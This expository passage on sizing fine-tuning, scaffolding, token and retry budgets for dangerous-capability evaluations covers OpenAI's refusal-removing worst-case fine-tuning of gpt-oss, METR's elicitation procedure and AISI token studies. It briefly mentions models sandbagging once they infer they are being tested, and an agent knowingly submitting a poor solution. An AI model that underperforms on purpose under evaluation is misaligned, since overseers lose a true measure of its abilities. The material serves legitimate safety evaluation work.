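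Anyone can download an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues divide its users into four groups: ordinary users, who run what others have published; skilled developers, who fine-tune with public tools on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it; and well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to the model developer's. The typical user's skill is a poor measure of the risk, because one capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

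A developer can't recall published weights, so people will keep applying new methods to them for years. Clymer doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community. Even a large fine-tuning budget may therefore produce a lower score than the public will eventually reach, so the developer needs a safety margin between the measured score and the score that would count as dangerous. Tse and colleagues accordingly recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one.

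The model usually has no fine-tuning budget of its own in deployment, since it can't retrain itself unless it gets compute and its own weights. Evaluators train the model only to remove its reasons for holding back, so how much money someone else might spend on it is irrelevant to the budget they choose.

Developers often leave the reference actor vague. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Several policies described no actor, and others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The most specific description, from the coding-model company Magic, was of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute on attacking critical infrastructure. An evaluator can set a budget from this description, but not from "well-resourced", which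 could mean almost any sum.

Zhang suggests describing actors by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each one limits a different part of a fine-tuning effort. Money buys compute, knowledge of the field determines whether the actor can assemble good training data, and time limits how often the actor can retry after a failed run. A virologist with $20,000 and a year might get further on a biology task than a ransomware gang with $1 million and a month.

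### From an actor to a sum of money

Zhang also gives rough price bands, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in one study of Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The $50,000 to $1 million band includes the September 11 attacks, which cost roughly $900,000, and buying a cluster of GPUs to fine-tune an open-weight model. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the next band, $1 million to $10 million, based on Wallace and colleagues. They assumed a budget of about this size for a hypothetical attacker, so the placement isn't evidence that any real group has spent that much.

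For the $100 million model, $1,000 of fine-tuning is 0.001% of the pretraining cost and $1 million is 1%. By Zhang's bands, $1,000 is less than many amateurs could spend, so the first team's failure would be weak evidence of what criminals could do with the weights. A million dollars would exceed the total cost of nearly all the plots in the European study, though a state could easily spend more.

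A budget set as a percentage of pretraining cost can be far below or above what an actor could spend. The main pretraining run of Olmo 3 cost just under $2 million, so a 1% rule would give its evaluators about $20,000. A group with $1 million could spend fifty times as much. For a model that cost $500 million to pretrain, the same rule would allow $5 million. A misuse budget should therefore start from the actor's means. The percentage is more useful when the reference actor is the model itself, because it gives a rough idea of how much the extra training could have added to what the model had already learned.

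Developers also have to divide their money between abilities, because spending 1% of the pretraining cost on each of 1,000 abilities would cost ten times as much as pretraining. Dividing 1% evenly among them would leave $1,000 for each, the sum that produced the 50% score. It makes more sense to spend more on the most dangerous abilities. For the same total, the developer could spend $100,000 on each of the eight most dangerous and about $200 on each of the other 992. OpenAI made a similar choice with its first open-weight reasoning models. Its safety framework tracks three categories of severe risk, and Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned for biology and hacking but not for self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level in that category and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

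Spending the whole budget on one run is a poor use of it, since a mistake in the settings could waste it all. Evaluators could instead make runs of $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The three smaller runs add only $111,000 to the total, and they show how the score changes with spending. Scores of 50%, 51%, 51% and 51% would suggest that more of the same training won't help, though this evidence is weaker if all four runs used the same poor data. If the scores were 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%, they would show that the model was still improving when the money ran out.

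### Why equal sums buy unequal results

In the comment exchange about the $100 million model, a better-curated dataset raised the score as much as a thousandfold increase in compute did. But the curated run was as cheap as the first one only if we ignore the work that went into the data. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to write each demonstration, the 1,000 demonstrations in the two-budget definition would cost $200,000. A team that reported only its compute could still describe the run as cheap.

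With real datasets, too, the data can cost far more than the compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach language models biology knowledge left out of their pretraining data. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour that the Olmo 3 paper assumes. The biology papers used for training came from WMDP, an existing research collection whose makers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. The researchers got these papers for free, but a group that had to assemble something similar might pay hundreds of times more for it than for the compute. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle for attackers, though they note that nobody has established how much extra effort on a dataset improves the result.

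More expensive data is not always better, either. Clymer points out that a model may perform worse by copying human experts than by using methods that suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Expert demonstrations might train that habit out of them. Wallace and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger internal model's successful solutions to hacking exercises, but it brought no improvement. Nor did it help to have the weaker model reword the solutions, in case it learned better from its own style of writing.

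The skill of the staff matters too. Wallace and colleagues worked at OpenAI and used the company's own system for training reasoning models. Another group with the same GPUs and data would probably get less out of them. OpenAI can treat that difference as a small safety margin against most attackers, but an academic laboratory spending the same amount on the same model can't. Readers therefore can't judge from a dollar figure alone which actors a budget matches. They also need the number of training examples, their source, the number of steps and failed runs, and some idea of who did the work.

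### Worst-case fine-tuning at OpenAI

The study by Wallace and colleagues is an example of a large budget. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know what the most capable attackers could do with them. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

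The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, which brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its general test scores. They then trained the model separately for biology and for hacking. In biology, scores rose considerably on many tests. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made a dataset for that weakness.

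The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open-weight model, when both could browse the web. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

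Hacking ability improved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 exercises from public competitions and tested it on harder, professional ones. The gain was small enough to be due to chance. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. The model had already had extensive training in such general skills.

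These results suggest that the size of a budget matters less than how it is spent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing. The hacking model had never refused in these tests and rarely benefited from browsing, so neither change helped it much. An evaluator with far less money could have made both changes and might have obtained much of the improvement in biology.

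The researchers also explain how they might have underestimated the model. Their datasets were fairly small and had gaps. For example, they included no newly discovered flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Extra compute would not have fixed any of these problems. They also compared their fine-tuned model with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, which made those models look weaker than they might be if an attacker fine-tuned them.

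OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that the model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking even after this fine-tuning, and that OpenAI released it. For open weights, a budget of millions of dollars fits the biology threshold even though few beginners could carry out such a training run, because a beginner could download a version that someone else had trained. By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were recommending worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing any frontier open-weight model.

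### Budgets counted in examples and steps

Wallace and colleagues state the budget they imagined for the attacker, but not how many training steps they ran. O'Brien and colleagues report their own fine-tuning budget in detail and compare it with those of ten earlier studies that tried to recover biology knowledge from language models by fine-tuning. The table gives the largest number of examples and the largest number of steps that each study reported, and these two numbers may come from different experiments.

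| Test | Different training examples | Training steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps among the ten earlier studies | 15 | 8 | Not listed |
| Most examples among the ten earlier studies | 54,258 | 500 | Not listed |
| Most steps among the ten earlier studies | 1,000 | 3,000 | Not listed |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | About 17 hours on two GPUs |
| Wallace and colleagues, hacking | 264 exercises | Not disclosed | Attacker's budget assumed to be seven figures in dollars |
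| Wallace and colleagues, biology | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Attacker's budget assumed to be seven figures in dollars |

The study with 8 steps used at most four examples per step, so its model saw no more than 32 examples, counting repeats. The models in *Deep Ignorance* saw 16 per step over 10,000 steps, for a total of 160,000, at least 5,000 times as many. A reader who learns only that a safeguard "survived fine-tuning" can't tell which of these budgets was used.

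O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing certain terms from research on dangerous biology. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless topics related to biological weapons. The model trained on all the documents answered 43% correctly, and the two main filtered models answered 34% and 35%. Guessing would give 25%.

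They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. The latter included models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no dangerous biology in it, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. Fine-tuning on harmless text is a useful test to run early because the training data is free.

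The budget was large compared with earlier studies but small compared with pretraining, at about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens and 0.2% of the GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run several thousand more at very little extra cost. So evaluators shouldn't stop at a number of steps that the reference actor could exceed by training overnight. It is more sensible to base the limit on how much good data the actor could obtain.

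An evaluator who uses the entire budget on fine-tuning, however large, can also miss what a combination of methods would find. None of the models, including those that combined filtering with circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing a passage with the answer. These results may not carry over to other kinds of model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on biological data, harmful knowledge may persist despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

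### Fine-tuning weaker models to forecast stronger ones

On some tests, language models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain level of general ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning lowers this level, and that more fine-tuning data lowers it further. They used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many stages of pretraining. Their tests included school mathematics problems and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

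They described the pattern with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower number means a better model. B is the score from guessing, and A is how quickly scores rise once they start to. E is the loss at which they start. A model whose loss is above E stays at the guessing level, and a model whose loss is below E does better. Fine-tuning on D examples changes the starting point according to a second formula:

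E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated k, α and C from many fine-tuning runs. As D grows, so does E, and weaker models start to do better than guessing. Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.0 when the model gets only a few examples in its prompt, and at 2.2 after fine-tuning on several hundred. A model with a loss of 2.1 would do no better than guessing in the first case but would show some ability in the second. An evaluator who only prompted it would report that it couldn't do the task. Under these formulas, the boundary between "able" and "unable" is a curve, and evaluators pick a point on it when they choose D.

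Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models to forecast when future models would do a task without fine-tuning. They varied the amount of data, sometimes using only a few hundred examples, and extrapolated the results back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Their predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four main tests. In some cases, they could predict when models would start to do the task from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point.

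The models and most of the tests are now far behind the state of the art, but the method gives evaluators a reason to spend more than the reference actor could. If a model does a dangerous task only after $1 million of fine-tuning, an amateur with $1,000 may be unable to misuse it. The same result also suggests that a somewhat better model might do the task with prompting alone. The smaller runs in a series of increasing budgets can therefore help evaluators both judge the present model and anticipate the next.

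Part of the improvement after fine-tuning can be trivial. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that hadn't reached the starting point, which they attributed largely to simple features of the data. Evaluators should allow for such gains before treating a few extra points as evidence of ability.

### An upper limit on the budget

A common objection to fine-tuning in evaluations is that training on enough text about a subject would raise almost any score. For example, a billion tokens of virology papers would presumably raise a model's score on a virology exam. If every model passes after enough training, evaluators learn little about the original model from a pass that took a very large budget.

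The objection is weaker at the budgets evaluators have used. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens of relevant biology were not enough to overcome the effects of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice practice, excluding any that touched on the filtered subjects. Scores on the biology questions rose by only about two points, for filtered and unfiltered models alike. But these were small models, and the objection is surely right at some larger budget. A billion tokens would be more than three times the largest budget in that study.

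The fine-tuning budget depends on the reference actor. If the worry is theft or open release, evaluators shouldn't stop just because the training has begun to teach the model something new. Anyone who has the weights can also train them on virology papers, and the resulting ability is part of the danger. The actor's resources set the first upper limit on the budget. Evaluators don't need to test the effect of $50 million of training if nobody who might misuse the model has that much money.

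Success is also weak evidence of the danger of releasing a model if the actor could train another available model to the same level for the same money. In the extreme case, as with Codex, pretraining makes no difference to the final result. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and models to isolate the risk it adds. A fair comparison would require spending the same fine-tuning budget on the other model, which would roughly double the cost. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this for all of their comparison models. They also warn against relying on the comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

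If the reference actor is the model itself, the limit has to be much lower. Training on a billion tokens of virology would give the model knowledge it wouldn't have in deployment, so a high score wouldn't show what it might do there. A more defensible maximum for each ability is about 1,000 demonstrations, as in the two-budget definition, spread over enough different tasks to make selective sandbagging difficult. For the $100 million model, a developer might reasonably spend $1 million to find out what thieves could do with it, but not use that run as evidence of what the model could have done alone.

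## Setting the prompting, scaffolding and inference budgets

Most of the hacking failures that remained after OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning came from poor use of time and tools, and more training did little to fix them. Evaluators can work on such problems without changing the model's weights by rewriting the prompt, improving the scaffold, or allowing more tokens and attempts. Anyone who can prompt a model can use some of these methods, so the methods need a budget even when the reference actor can't fine-tune.

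Evaluators can plot how the score changes as they allow more tokens and attempts, but it's hard to know in advance how much work on prompts and scaffolds will be enough.

### METR's procedure

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published elicitation guidelines in 2024. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without evaluators having to make every improvement themselves.

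Evaluators try out prompts, tools and scaffolds on a development set of tasks, which they can study as closely as they like, and keep a separate test set for the final score. If they used only one set, they might tune a prompt to the quirks of those tasks, and the score would overstate what the model can do on others. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of this overfitting. It also suggests running a less closely tuned agent, in case the tuning has lowered the test score.

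The first round is basic elicitation. Evaluators fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions and use tools, which most commercial models can already do. They then give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands and read the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the model or scaffold has several versions, they use whichever scores highest.

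Evaluators then run the development set and read the transcripts of the failures. METR sorts these failures into three types. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix could cause trouble elsewhere. For example, if an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on the next.

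Evaluators fix or work around every spurious failure, do their best to address the rest, and run the development set again. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or when they have dealt with the five most important types and new ones are appearing. METR thus defines this part of the budget by the number of problems to address and sets no fixed limit on hours or money.

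On the test set, evaluators still correct spurious failures. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs the same way if they decided to during development. All other failures count as failures. An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure has an explanation and is in the right category.

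Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The declaration covers only methods already known to work. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produced large gains within a week.

### Judging ability from a failed run

When evaluators count a failed run as a success, they credit the model with an ability it didn't show. Reviewing failures is therefore a judgment about latent ability, and it can change the verdict. Suppose a model completes 20 of 50 test tasks. One reviewer classes 12 of the 30 failures as spurious and counts them as successes, for a score of 64%. A stricter reviewer counts only four as spurious, for a score of 48%. If the developer sets its danger threshold at 50%, the two reviewers reach opposite verdicts from the same transcripts.

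Rerunning the tasks is safer, because counting a refusal to write an exploit as a success assumes that the model could write one, and it may not be able to. If the first reviewer fixed the causes of those 12 failures and the model then completed seven of the tasks, its score would be 54%. The other five tasks would have had a second problem that was not visible until the first was fixed.

METR offers some tests for whether a failure caused by the model's habits is spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct the failure, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. A model that always assumes the task is easier than it looks has a habit that a line in the prompt might correct, whereas one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgment. A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if a short general note, such as today's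 date or how the tools work, would help on every task. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, the failure is real.

Some failures are still hard to classify with these tests. When an agent runs out of tokens, for example, the failure could belong to any of the three categories. It is spurious if someone set the limit incorrectly, a tradeoff if the agent was too careful, and real if the agent can't predict how many tokens its plans will use. A reviewer has to infer the reason from the transcript, and to call the failure spurious, they also have to determine what the correct limit would have been.

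METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three types are natural groups. METR's *Resources* estimates that an experienced small team could finish the procedure within a month. It warns that misclassified failures can raise or lower the score, and that some limitations may never appear as a specific failure that a reviewer could correct. For instance, a model might choose a mediocre plan and carry it out without an obvious mistake. The guidelines also guard against evaluators who want a low score. If excluding or rerunning tasks lowers the result significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

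Other evaluators use looser procedures. AISI's checklist calls for researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep training and test data separate, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. Researchers there also report techniques that failed, so colleagues don't use their own budgets retrying them.

### How much a better scaffold helps

One scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, which suggests that scaffolding deserves a large share of the budget. More recent evidence suggests the gains shrink once evaluators have a competent scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the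 result and acts again.

The comparison measured the length of task each model could complete. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and ReAct, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One reason may be that people mostly use these tools interactively. In the transcripts, GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 noticed at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. Prompts that discourage giving up early might have fixed some of this, and METR thought they could produce moderate gains. The researcher also found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers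 because they contained spaces or line breaks. Those answers were rescored, since the error made the new scaffolds look worse than they were.

An evaluator starting from a bare prompt should therefore expect large gains from the first few weeks of scaffold work and smaller ones from the following months. But this comparison covers only two models on software tasks. The GPT-4 Turbo result came from a scaffold with tools suited to finding security flaws, and a specialised scaffold may still help in other areas where general-purpose scaffolds lack the right tools.

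### AISI's study of token limits

A good scaffold is of little use if the agent has to stop halfway through the task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. An agent normally uses many of its tokens rereading its earlier work at every step, so 50 million tokens allow less new work than one might expect. AISI's scaffold condensed the agent's earlier work during the run to keep long runs within the context window.

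Until late 2025, low token limits rarely affected scores much. Older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped making progress before reaching the limit, so extra tokens mostly added cost. From about November 2025, new models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and the same limits began to cut off runs that were still making progress.

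About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the gain per doubling is constant, it is about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

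McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's cyber data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 hacking exercises. The token limit also affects the measured pace of progress. AISI later found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

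AISI also found a way to estimate in advance how many tokens a task requires. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that count with the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Under the fitted relationship, a task that takes a person ten times as long requires between five and ten times as many tokens. An evaluator who caps a week-long task at 10 million tokens can expect a failure whatever the model's ability. The estimate covers only tasks that some agent solved, so the hardest tasks may need more tokens than it predicts.

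### Where extra tokens help

How scores change with tokens varies considerably by subject. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limits for six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
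| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more would raise a run's score by more than eight points. The gains in software were small because the usual limits were already generous. HealthBench's usual limit, by contrast, was tiny, but a budget more than 600 times larger still made almost no difference.

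Scores also depend on what the agent may do with its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer, then invited them to refine it or try something substantially different. Average scores rose by 6 to 17 points from the first submission to the last, depending on the benchmark. In one condition, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Evaluators should allow such feedback only if the reference actor could get it too. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but someone asking an obscure chemistry question may have no way to check the answer.

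Budgets for long projects have become much larger. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents must rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. An engineer working without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10, which would presumably have been too little to rebuild the toolkit.

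### Repeated attempts

Evaluators can also use their tokens to start again from the beginning. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Suppose that evaluators make 100 attempts and all of them fail. This would happen 74% of the time if the true success rate were 0.3%, so the result does little to rule that rate out. But at that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

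| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 30 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 9% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 3%, and evaluators would need about 1,000 to rule out rates above 0.3%. Medical researchers have long warned against reading zero events as zero risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces a classic discussion of this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

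Developers often make far fewer attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published results. Anthropic had scored models on whether they solved a challenge at least once in 30 attempts. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the complexity of the challenge. Thirty attempts would miss an ability with a 1% success rate about three times out of four.

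Extra attempts can cost evaluators much more than attackers. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 on an average run, so 1,000 attempts at one task would cost about $10,000. That is well below $50,000, the upper limit on the cost of nearly all the terrorist plots in the European study. Getting the same assurance on each of 71 exercises would cost evaluators about $710,000, while an attacker may need only one exploit to work. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a software tool that eases the problem somewhat by ending runs where estimates are already precise or stable and continuing where they remain uncertain.

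This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model misreads the instructions the same way every time, its thousandth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first. Sandbagging has a similar effect. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy once it infers it is being tested, that strategy limits how much evidence any number of attempts can provide. The 1,000 failures might then provide little more evidence than one. Varying the prompt, the tools and the starting conditions makes the attempts less alike, though it can't guarantee independence.

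The success rate also has to be the rate for one task. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of single attempts. If every task had that success rate, four independent attempts would produce at least one pass on 98.8% of the tasks. The actual figure was 79.2%, because the model passed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The benchmark also counted attempts blocked by the provider's safety filter as failures that METR's procedure would probably class as spurious.

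The person making the attempts must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy for a software exploit, which either works or doesn't, but much harder for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try. Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 plans, three of which would work, and has a checker that approves all three but also wrongly approves 1% of the bad ones. The attacker still has to find out which of about 13 candidates work. That may be manageable, but if the checker wrongly approved 20%, there would be about 200. A failure may also prevent further attempts, for example if a hacker sets off an alarm.

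The number of attempts evaluators make should depend on whether the reference actor could easily check the results and retry without being caught. If so, 100 failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If each attempt takes a month in a laboratory, 100 is probably more than the actor could make.

### Stopping when the curve flattens

A natural rule for the inference budget is to keep raising it until the score stops rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" in this way, checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

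McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical test for whether the curve has flattened. They subtract the score at half the token limit from the score at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. The result is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if it is below one percentage point. A model that scores 40.0% at 5 million tokens and 40.2% at 10 million is gaining about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so its curve counts as flat. If it scored 41.0% at 10 million, the rate would be about 3.3 points, and the evaluators should test with more tokens.

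METR used a less formal check in its scaffold comparison. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code didn't seem to have levelled off at 8 million tokens, so the researcher raised the limit to 32 million. The result barely changed, so this one extra measurement gave good evidence that the original token limit had not distorted the comparison.

But curves can flatten for different reasons, which the slope alone can't distinguish. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Mythos preview levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

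An average score can also level off even though the model could solve an important task with more attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt on each of nine tasks and a 1 in 2,000 chance on a tenth. Its expected score is about 90% after 10 attempts per task and 90.5% after 100. McFadyen and colleagues' formula, applied to attempts, would count this curve as flat, but the score would reach 94% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000. If the tenth task is the dangerous one, evaluators who stop at 100 attempts will probably miss the model's ability to do it.

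Real benchmarks contain problems that models rarely solve in a single attempt. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems improved much more slowly, because a small share of problems with very low success rates produced most of the late gains. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of success rates across problems and using it to forecast how the average will improve with more attempts. In their simulations, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. Evaluators could use such a forecast to judge whether a plateau in performance is likely to last.

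Sometimes the curve flattens because the agent is stuck. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, a run ended early if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. When the model got no feedback on correctness, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench. More tokens could hardly have helped those runs, but a fresh start might have. On HealthBench, where extra tokens had added almost nothing, splitting the same number of tokens across ten separate attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one answer scoring above the median from 50% to 78%.

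Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, examined when agents should start again. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems and compared the best solution an agent had found at different points. They measured this improvement against what independent attempts would achieve. If one person makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, there is a 10/11 chance that the best of the eleven is among the first person's ten. An agent that learns from its own work should improve faster than this as it spends more tokens. Several agents did at first, but at the largest budgets all four improved more slowly than independent attempts would.

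Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions on a shape-packing problem. This beat a single long session by a margin equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and ten short sessions by a margin equivalent to about 89%. Each of the ten sessions was apparently too short to make the best use of its start. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators therefore can't assume that either one long attempt or many short ones will bring out the most ability.

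A curve that flattens under one method shows only that the method has stopped helping. The GPT-4 Turbo scaffold shows how much a better method can raise the score. Still, some plateaus are probably genuine. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. It estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference.

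A plateau found with one model may also be a poor guide to the next. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of compute per task used in their training from models that keep improving beyond it. For the first kind, evaluators could reasonably stop at the training limit. Tillman thinks the second kind is more recent and makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder.

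Irregular has proposed a different measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise as agents waste tokens on hopeless runs. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. That budget suits a criminal who wants many cheap exploits, but it can be too low for a state spy agency that wants only one. Suppose attempts cost $2 and succeed 5% of the time at a low limit, and cost $10 and succeed 15% of the time at a high one. The cost per success rises from $40 to about $67, so the rule favours the low limit. But if agents at the high limit can also crack a target that they never crack at the low one, the spy agency would pay the difference.

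Evaluators can guard against a misleading plateau by reserving part of the budget to try a different method. A team with $10,000 might spend $7,000 raising the token limit until the score stops rising, then review the failures on the most dangerous unsolved tasks and spend the remaining $3,000 on a new scaffold or a few separate sessions. If the score jumps, the method caused the first plateau, and the team needs a larger budget before it can report that the model cannot do the task.

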